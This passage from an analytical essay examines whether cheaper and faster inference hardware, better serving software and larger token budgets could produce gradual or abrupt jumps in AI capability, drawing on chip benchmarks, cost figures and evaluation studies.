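If companies use hardware as soon as it pays, chip rents should climb as models improve, dip when a large batch of new chips arrives, and recover within months as cheaper computing attracts new users. If a large overhang remains, rents could stay flat or low for years and then jump within weeks, without warning. An early test is SpaceX's offer of the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up, which are available for delivery in early 2027 at about $5 an hour, some 23% below the late-November price. Christiano's view implies that somebody will rent them at around that price, and that they won't sit idle while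 models keep improving.

Utilisation is weaker evidence, because both sides can accept that most chips are busy. People who believe in gradual change should expect old chips to stay rented and unsold servers to sell. Someone who expects an overhang would focus more on output per chip, and would look for a new method that suddenly gets several times as much useful work from existing hardware.

The share of computing that companies use for internal research may be the best sign of whether progress will be gradual or sudden. Christiano expects AI to double the speed of AI research over something like a year, then again in perhaps six months, then three. If so, companies should shift chips to research gradually as AI becomes more useful for it. A sudden jump would more likely begin with a company taking much of its capacity away from paying customers at once. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI instead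 shifted its share of computing towards customers. But Epoch AI's figures are yearly, so outsiders would probably first notice a switch made over a few days through tighter usage limits, which were already common in 2026 for ordinary commercial reasons.

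## Whether inference hardware improves in steps or along a trend

Chip makers release new designs every year or two, so a company that keeps all its hardware busy could still see its models become cheaper or faster in steps. The size of each step depends on what limited the model on the old hardware, which varies with how many people a rack serves at once.

### Reading the weights

Epoch AI calculates how fast a GB200 rack could run Kimi K2.6. The rack reads memory at 576 TB a second, so it takes about 0.87 milliseconds to read the model's 500 GB of weights, which it must do once for each token. A single user could therefore get at most about 1,150 tokens a second, however quickly the chips do arithmetic.

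All the requests in a batch share that pass. Each further user adds only the reading of a KV cache, which for a request of 8,000 tokens is about 280 MB and takes 0.0005 milliseconds. If *B* users each want an answer of 1,000 tokens, the reading takes 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds in total. The arithmetic, including the work of processing everyone's prompts, takes 1.5*B* milliseconds. The chips can do both at once, so the batch takes as long as the slower of the two:

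*t* = max(869 + 0.5*B*, 1.5*B*) milliseconds.

| Users on the rack (*B*) | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 |
| 435 | 920 | 400,000 |
| 870 | 766 | 667,000 |
| 1,740 | 383 | 667,000 |

As the number of users sharing the rack grows from one to 870, each user's speed falls by a third while the rack's total output rises 580-fold. Beyond 870 users, the arithmetic takes longer than reading data from memory, so total output stops rising and each new user slows down all the others. With requests of 25,000 tokens, this happens beyond only 130 users.

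The cost per token falls steeply as the number of users rises. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the full cost of owning and running a GB200 at $1.84 per chip per hour, or about $132 per hour for the rack. At that rate, a million tokens cost $32 with one user and less than 6 cents with 870.

Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that real chips achieve about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and lose another 5 milliseconds at each step to communication and scheduling. In a fuller version of the model that includes speculative decoding (a small language model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together), correcting for these losses reduces output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second per rack.

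A single user loses much more. At 30% of the rated bandwidth, a pass through the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the fixed delay brings the total to 7.9 milliseconds, or about 127 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Doubling the memory bandwidth would make the model only about 23% faster for this user, while removing the delay would make it 2.7 times faster. The three corrections are rough averages that also include other effects, but they suggest that a chip designer could get a large jump in speed without a breakthrough in memory.

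Most customers get fewer than 127 tokens a second. In Epoch AI's spot checks, GPT-5.5 generated 30–35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 40–45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50–60.

### Growth in capacity

The world's total AI hardware capacity has grown fairly smoothly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Total memory bandwidth is growing somewhat faster than computing power, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, growth in total computing power will slow towards the same rate.

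*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) derives the 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents from an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Computing power grew 2.6-fold in the same year, so each unit of it could run 1.8 times as many agents as it could a year earlier.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) shows how memory can have this effect, using replayed recordings of agents in real coding sessions. The median request to one model contained 88,000 tokens. Nvidia's B300 chip has 50% more memory than its B200, but the weights take up the same space on both, so the B300 has about twice as much room left for caches (43 million tokens against 22 million). A server with B300s ran 384 sessions at once and had 91% of the text it needed already in its fast memory, compared with 196 sessions and 73% for a server with B200s.

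Almost any new inference chip will look like a jump when compared with Epoch AI's trend of 30% a year in the cost-effectiveness of chips. That trend measures computation per dollar, and chips have improved much faster than that at running agents. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 delivers 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 on Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion weights. The two chips came out about three years apart, which implies a gain of about 2.3-fold a year. Part of the gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support, and part may come from programmers tuning their software for newer chips.

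### How much of the falling price is hardware

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 13-fold a year, but most of the fall did not come from better chips. The measure includes any model, so the price drops when a small new model matches a large old one, even if the hardware is the same.

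*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this price falls six times faster than the price of computing. If both are measured on a logarithmic scale, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year, and cheaper computing accounts for a sixth of the fall in this price. Using the 30% figure instead, chips account for a tenth.

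*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's example of OpenAI's o3, which cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a difficult science exam in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of about 725-fold. Chips improving by 30% a year would have cut the price by a factor of about 1.5 over the same period. The remaining factor of nearly 500 came from better models, better serving software and changes in profit margins.

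Ibarra and colleagues compare Nvidia's new Rubin racks with GB200 hardware running 2025 software and the same hardware running July 2026 software, which gives some idea of how much serving software contributes. At low speeds, Rubin is a little over twice as cheap per token as the GB200 with 2025 software but only 1.5 times as cheap as the GB200 with 2026 software, so about a year of software work made the GB200 some 1.4 times cheaper to run. The same comparison gives a factor of between three and five at 150 tokens a second per user, and about 1.7 at 200.

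| Source of the fall | Approximate yearly factor | Does it help a model whose weights stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.3 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Better serving software | 1.4 to 5 | Yes |
| Smaller and better models, and everything else | 2 to 7 | No |
| Total | 13 | |

The last factor is 13 divided by the product of the other two. This estimate is crude because the software figures come from one model on one type of machine during its first year or so, when programmers still had a lot to improve.

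For a fixed model, software may matter more than new chips, and it can arrive faster. According to DataCentreNews UK, Nvidia says improvements to one of its software packages made GB200s up to five times better at low-latency work in four months. Chips improving by 30% a year would take about six years to match that. Operators can install new software on thousands of existing racks within days, whereas new chips have to be manufactured and installed in data centres.

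Customers may see little of either gain. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of the same model fell only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell by about half each year, far slower than the 13-fold decline. Roodman tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. Zhu's quality-adjusted estimate is fragile, because it shifts by two thirds when benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data are left out.

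Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled the saving on each token. Chips were scarce in 2026, so providers probably also had little reason to pass on savings from better hardware. If an operator's costs fell tenfold, the savings could therefore reach customers slowly, while the operator could use the whole gain internally from the first day.

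### Rubin and Jalapeño

Nvidia began shipping Rubin racks in the summer of 2026, and buyers can run almost any large model on them. A Rubin chip reads memory 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor but costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, nearly twice as much as a GB200. In early tests by the cloud company CoreWeave on the open model DeepSeek R1, Rubin's advantage depended heavily on how fast each user wanted the answer.

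At up to 100 tokens a second, Rubin is about 1.5 times cheaper per token than a GB200 with current software, which almost exactly matches a 30% yearly trend over the year and a half between them. At 200 to 250 tokens a second, it is three times cheaper. The GB200 can't run faster than 250 tokens a second, and the newer GB300 can't run faster than 300. Only Rubin can reach 350, where it costs $4.18 per million tokens.

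An old machine running close to its top speed can serve very few users, so a new one can exceed its output at that speed by almost any multiple. This effect may explain much of the gain NVIDIA advertises, which is up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt for agents at 160 tokens a second.

Jalapeño is a new design that OpenAI built with the chip company Broadcom to run models rather than train them. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's racks on three open models, using requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000.

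| Model | Nvidia rack | Peak output per kilowatt | Time to complete a request | Top speed for one user (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times higher | 1.80 s down to 1.03 s | 535 up to 1,459 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times higher | 5.99 s down to 1.65 s | 169 up to 700 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times higher | 5.31 s down to 1.56 s | 182 up to 694 |

The gains in speed are much larger than the gains in output. Jalapeño's memory can move 15.4 TB a second per chip, against 8 TB for the GB300, but this alone would not quadruple the speed. OpenAI also keeps each part of the model and its caches close to the circuits that use them, which cuts the delays between steps. That fits Epoch AI's estimate that, for a single user, fixed delays take more time than reading the weights.

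OpenAI is short of electricity, so output per kilowatt matters to the company, but this is a different measure from output per chip. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes that the GB300 draws twice as much power as Jalapeño but produces 20–25% more per chip package.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed the results, but they think Jalapeño should be compared with Rubin rather than Blackwell, because it uses the same new generation of memory as Rubin and will reach data centres later. Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt than Rubin and about the same number per dollar. It does so without speculative decoding, a technique Rubin was using that typically cuts the cost of a token by a factor of three to five. Once OpenAI adds it, Jalapeño's tokens could become much cheaper than Rubin's.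 However, the tests used short, single requests. Agents' long sessions strain caches and networks more, and OpenAI had not yet published results for those.

OpenAI plans to install the first Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most production in late 2027. The next goal is 100 megawatts. Each rack of 128 chips, with its host computers, uses about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips. That is 2% of the number of Blackwell chips in Nvidia's racks at the end of 2025. OpenAI has no plans to sell the chip to anyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

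### Chips that keep the weights on the processor

Chips from Cerebras, Groq and Taalas avoid the delay of fetching weights from separate memory. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer of silicon, the disc that factories normally cut into many chips. Its third version holds 44 GB of SRAM, which it can read at 21,000 TB a second, 36 times the rate of an entire GB200 rack. Reading the weights therefore takes almost no time, but each wafer has little memory. Kimi K2.6 would need 12 wafers, leaving about 28 GB for caches, enough for 100 users with 8,000 tokens each. A GB200 rack has room for about 46,000 such users.

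When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, it ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, at about 1,800 tokens a second for 10 cents per million tokens. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems through 2028, far more than Jalapeño's first target. A month later it put GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a fast coding model, on Cerebras machines at more than 1,000 tokens a second. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño run what appears to be the same model at 1.2 milliseconds a token, or about 830 tokens a second, so wafer-scale chips like Cerebras's are no longer the only ones in this speed range.

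Groq's original chip holds only 230 MB, so storing Kimi K2.6's weights would take nearly 2,200 chips, with no room left for caches. Groq used large groups of these chips to sell access to open models. In 2024 it ran Llama 3.1 8B at about 750 tokens a second for less than 10 cents per million tokens. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder.

Taalas goes furthest by building the weights of a single model into the chip's circuits. Its first chip runs Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second. A Blackwell chip could read that model's weights at most 2,000 times a second, even at 4 bits each. Taalas made the chip available to the public in February 2026 through a demonstration chatbot and a trial service for developers. The company said the chip cost a twentieth as much to build as conventional hardware.

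The chip can't run the next model. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, newer models on ordinary chips would cancel a twentyfold cost advantage in about 14 months, and manufacturing the chip would use up some of that time. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 Taalas chips, which would lose some speed because they would have to exchange data for every token.

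### The size of the steps

The table converts these gains into years of progress, first at the 30% yearly trend in computation per dollar and then at the 2.3-fold trend implied by the agent tests. The speed rows are only a rough guide, because neither trend measures speed for a single user and no long record of that speed exists.

| Gain | Factor | Years at 1.3 a year | Years at 2.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
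| Rubin over GB200, price at up to 100 tokens a second | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rubin over GB200, price at 200–250 tokens a second | 3 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Jalapeño over Blackwell, peak output per kilowatt | 1.5–1.9 | 1.5–2.4 | 0.5–0.8 |
| Jalapeño over Blackwell, top speed for one user | 2.7–4.1 | 3.8–5.4 | 1.2–1.7 |
| Jalapeño over Blackwell, output per kilowatt at Blackwell's top speed | 54–104 | 15–18 | 4.8–5.6 |
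| Taalas over Cerebras, speed on Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 8.6 | 2.7 |

If we subtract the time that actually passed, none of this hardware shows a discontinuity in price at ordinary speeds, and Rubin is close to the trend. Jalapeño's top speed is up to four years ahead of the slower trend, assuming Blackwell is a year older. That is a real step, but less than the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial. Taalas is about seven years ahead of the slower trend, but only for a small model from 2024.

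The only result above ten years is Jalapeño's output at speeds that Blackwell can barely reach. This comparison overstates Jalapeño's advance, because Cerebras was already selling similar speeds and Rubin will offer some of them before Jalapeño is common. Still, the result reflects the change that deserves most attention. A rack running a large model at several hundred tokens a second used to lose nearly all of its output, and with the new chips it loses much less. On Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño still delivers 37% of its peak output at a speed where a GB300 delivers 1%.

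Slow production makes even this a gradual change for the world as a whole. If a new chip does three times the work of an old one and makes up a tenth of those in use, average output per chip is only 20% higher. But the owner of the first racks gets the full gain at once. An agent that writes a million tokens in sequence needs about eight hours at the 35 tokens a second that customers commonly get, an hour and a half at the GB300's top speed, and 24 minutes at Jalapeño's. OpenAI could give its own researchers that speed months before the chip made any visible difference to ChatGPT.

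## How much more a fixed model can do with more inference

Writing a million tokens in 24 minutes is worth paying for only if a model can do more with a million tokens than with a hundred thousand. The same is true of cheaper hardware, which lets an operator use more tokens on each task for the same money.

### Three ways to spend more tokens

The simplest way to use more inference is to let one copy of the model work for longer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and with more inference it can check those steps, drop a bad approach or try a new one. An agent can also run programs and use the results. Eventually the text fills the model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. Operators then use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary.

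An operator can also run many copies of the model on the same task and keep the best answer. To pick it, the operator can test each answer with a program, have another model score the answers, or choose the most common one.

Finally, several agents can divide a task, for example by each writing one part of a program. Agents can behave differently in groups than they do alone. Researchers seem to have measured this division of work less thoroughly than longer reasoning and repeated attempts.

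The best way to use more inference depends on whether tokens or time are scarce. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested a model with 32 billion weights on competition mathematics problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but parallel attempts with a majority vote reached it up to 1.6 times faster. Faster chips weaken the case for parallel attempts, because they shorten the wait for a long chain of reasoning.

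### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
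|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

On a single task, a tenfold increase in attempts can raise the chance of success from 10% to 63%, which might look like a new ability. But the average success rate over many tasks rises smoothly, because harder tasks need more attempts to reach the same chance of success.

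*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports how a model's success rate changes with repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in public software, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the faults in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt.

If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed, 25 attempts would have fixed almost 99% of them. The real chances were therefore very unequal, and 44% of the faults survived all 250 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, *c*, often follows the formula

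*c* = exp(*ak*<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to the data. A curve through the two SWE-bench results has *a* = −1.84 and *b* = −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that the researchers measured. By the same curve, ten attempts would fix about 32% of the faults and 1,000 attempts about 65%. Each tenfold increase adds roughly 15 points.

More attempts can't help if the chance of success is zero. Pythia, a family of small open models, solved none of the problems in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

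### Recognising a right answer

These results count a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so somebody still has to find the right attempt. A program could do this for the software faults by running tests on every proposed fix, and a proof checker such as Lean can do it for formal proofs by verifying each step.

Without a reliable way to check answers, most of the benefit of extra attempts can disappear. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics word problems. At least one answer was right for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts, and for 98.4% with 10,000. But when the researchers chose one final answer per problem, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, the better method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same hundredfold increase in attempts.

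Voting fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If 1% of its answers are right and 5% give the same wrong number, a vote over ten answers might pick the right one by luck, but a vote over 10,000 almost certainly won't.

An imperfect checker has a similar weakness. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are right. That share falls to about half if the model is right 1% of the time, and to 9% if it is right 0.1% of the time. More attempts produce more accepted answers but don't change these shares, so harder tasks need a more accurate checker.

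Cheaper inference should therefore help most in programming, mathematics and computer security, where a program can often test the answer. No program can test a legal argument or a business plan in this way, so an operator who generates 1,000 versions can't be sure of finding the best. A model can still improve either one by reviewing its own draft.

### Trading training against inference

If extra inference can make up for a weaker model, it should be possible to measure how much training computation a given amount of inference computation can replace. Andy Jones, who had warned of an overhang after GPT-3, measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks on boards of different sizes, then varied how many positions a network could examine before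 each move, from 1 to 512.

On the largest board, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search during play. For any one network, more search helped a lot over a middle range and then less and less. Strength rose smoothly with computation, though Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some level. He cautioned that the smooth rise might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

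Jones also noticed that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the time. The same thing happens if each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Skilled play may therefore have something in common with making many attempts and keeping the best.

For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, summarises their estimate that 10 to 100 times more inference can substitute for a roughly tenfold increase in training. It also gives a newer example from a difficult science exam, on which models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6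 million, about 14 times as many.

The smaller models also need less computation per token. If developers size their models for efficient training, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the weights, so each token takes about a third as much computation. Generating fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation. However, Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says that extra inference can substitute for training only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, beyond which returns diminish.

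Extra inference also helps less on very hard problems. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. They trained it to revise its answers and trained a second model to score each step of a solution. To measure difficulty, they had the original model try every problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five levels by its success rate. They then compared their model, given extra inference, with one about 14 times larger that answered once. For the same total computation, the smaller model often did better on easy and intermediate problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference brought very little benefit, and a larger model was a better use of the computation.

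The comparison also depends on how much a model will write during its working life. Suppose a small model trains on *X* tokens and writes *Y* tokens in use, and a larger one has *M* times as many weights. Training costs about three times as much per token as writing. For the same total computation, the small model can write

*M* + 3(*M* − 1)*X*/*Y*

times as many tokens per task as the large one. With *M* = 14, that is 53 times as many if *X* and *Y* are equal. It falls to 18 if the model writes ten times as much text as it trained on, and rises to 404 if it writes a tenth as much. Long reasoning by a small model therefore makes most sense for rare, valuable tasks. A chip that makes only inference cheaper would tilt the balance further towards small models that think for longer.

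### One model at several budgets

The clearest recent evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models. The researchers raised token limits far above the usual ones and ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, ten times on each task in five tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs the software reported whether each answer was right.

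The table gives the average gain from the top of the usual range to the new limit. The fourth column shows this gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as flat once a tenfold increase would add less than one point.

| Test | Tokens per run | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Where the curve flattens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Early for the two oldest models; most newer ones are still rising at the limit |
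| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | Not within the limit for any model |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | Between the two budgets for most models |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Varies by model |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | Within 16,000 tokens for every model |

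TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its usual budget was already close to the new limit. Its curve is nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from 12 problems and varies widely between models.

Gains from more inference are most persistent in computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solvable with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

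AISI also tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. In later tests, performance did level off for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to have reached the limit of its ability, and for Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

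Gains level off much sooner on easier tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) estimated the effect of smaller budgets by counting a success only if the model had used no more than a given number of tokens. Gains slowed sharply after about 150,000 tokens, and most successes needed fewer than 2.5 million. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest gains at high budgets may not continue for all software tasks.

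These curves make sense if longer jobs need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks, the two rose roughly in proportion. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, a model used up to a billion tokens rebuilding existing programs and made progress on work that would take an engineer weeks.

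Newer models get more from a large budget. Most of their advantage comes from solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less from using fewer tokens. They also have less need for fresh starts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget:

| Test | Success in one long run | Success in at least one of ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs start to do better |
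|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

The ten-run scores assume that someone can recognise the best answer, and this assumption matters most for the medical questions. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse when they split their budget across ten runs.

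Attempts within one run were far from independent. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Telling the model that an answer was wrong helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

### When longer reasoning makes results worse

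The curves from McFadyen and colleagues can't fall, because a run counts as a success once it produces any right answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their right answers and the rate didn't change. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Gema and colleagues as evidence that longer runs can hurt performance.

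Models can also waste extra tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular calculated the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost was high at very small budgets because few attempts succeeded. It fell as the budget grew, then rose again as models spent tokens on approaches that had already failed. Cheaper chips reduce the cost of those tokens but do not help models abandon failed approaches.

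### Better software around the same model

A model's score can rise sharply with no change in its weights or hardware. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares two versions of the software that connects the model to the games. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

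| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

More effort made the runs cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer actions. But the setup mattered far more than the effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning turned off. On cases the model solved in both setups, the adapted setup used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster.

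GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shows the same pattern. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% in an adapted one. The new model gained less than 8 points over its predecessor's best score in the standard setup, while changing the setup added about 30. Part of that 30-point gain may have come from restoring information that the model needed and the standard setup discarded. Even so, an operator using the standard setup could have made this improvement overnight.

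A faster chip could raise a model's score on a timed test even if the model did exactly the same work. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) tested OpenAI models on command-line tasks with two programs, Codex and Terminus-2. Codex did much better under the usual time limits, mainly because it was faster. Most of its lead disappeared when the researchers extended the limits to as much as 32 times their usual length.

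### The hardware gain that would match a new model

Successive models in the AISI tests came out three to six months apart. AISI's security results allow an estimate of how much extra inference an old model needs to match newer ones for six months.

AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon thus grew sevenfold with 20 times as many tokens, or roughly as the budget to the power of 0.65. At the smaller budget, new models have doubled the horizon every 4.7 months, which multiplies it by 2.4 in six months. To match a model released six months later, an old model would need 2.4<sup>1/0.65</sup>, or about 4, times as many tokens. AISI finds that progress over the past year looks about 60% faster at the larger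 budget, and at that rate the old model would need about 9 times as many.

The figure is higher for the simulated network attack. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8 in 18 months, or about 1.8-fold every six months. A tenfold larger budget raised performance at most 1.59-fold, so matching six months of progress would take at least 18 times as many tokens.

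The last two columns show how long hardware would take to make up the difference without raising the cost of a task. They use the yearly improvement in computation per dollar (1.3-fold) and in chips' performance on agent tasks (2.3-fold).

| Improvement to match | Hardware gain needed | Years at 1.3 a year | Years at 2.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of new models, by time horizon | 4–9 times | 5–8 | 1.6–2.6 |
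| Six months of new models, on the network attack | at least 18 times | 11 | 3.5 |
| Ten times more training compute, on the science exam | 14 times | 10 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol's cost advantage over GPT-6 Astra | about 7 times | 7 | 2.3 |

The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which found that GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra for 15% of the cost per task. ARC Prize had published its results for GPT-6 Astra only two and a half months earlier.

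Ordinary chip improvement is therefore too slow to keep an old model level with new ones. Nvidia's Rubin is 1.5 to 3 times cheaper per token than the previous generation, which falls short of even the lowest estimate. If the cost per token fell tenfold overnight, an old model would gain roughly as much on the security tasks as five to ten months of new models bring. That would be a noticeable jump, but customers who care enough about a result can already get the same improvement by paying for ten times as many tokens, or about $100 for a run that normally costs $10. Cheaper hardware would mostly make that performance available to people who wouldn't pay $100.

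The effect of a thousandfold fall is harder to judge, because few experiments cover such a wide range. Brown and colleagues' formula suggests that it could raise a 16% success rate at fixing software faults to about 65%, if tests can identify the right fixes.

Faster hardware can make an older model as fast as a newer one without making it as capable. *GPT-6 Astra* describes simulations by OpenAI in which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Running Sol 1.9 times faster would match Astra's time, but Sol would still score about seven points lower.

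On some tasks, no hardware gain alone would let an older model match a newer one. Newer models solved somewhat more of HealthBench's medical questions than older ones, but using 625 times as many tokens raised the average score by only 0.3 points. An older model could have caught up only if somebody had picked out its best answers, and judging answers to medical questions may take a doctor.

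## Whether gradual gains in compute produce abrupt changes in behaviour

Models can suddenly start to succeed at a single task while their average results improve smoothly. Sometimes only the score jumps, because the scoring rule gives no credit for partial progress. In other cases the task or the market has a real threshold, such as a deadline or the cost of a person's time, and a small improvement is enough to cross it. Some behaviour may also appear only when many copies of a model interact.

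### Scores that hide steady progress

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They list dozens of examples besides the jump in arithmetic that Ganguli and colleagues reported. In one test, a model must judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example first, and its developers suspected its design was at fault. Google's PaLM had the same basic design but took about eight times as much computation to train, and it later beat chance, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

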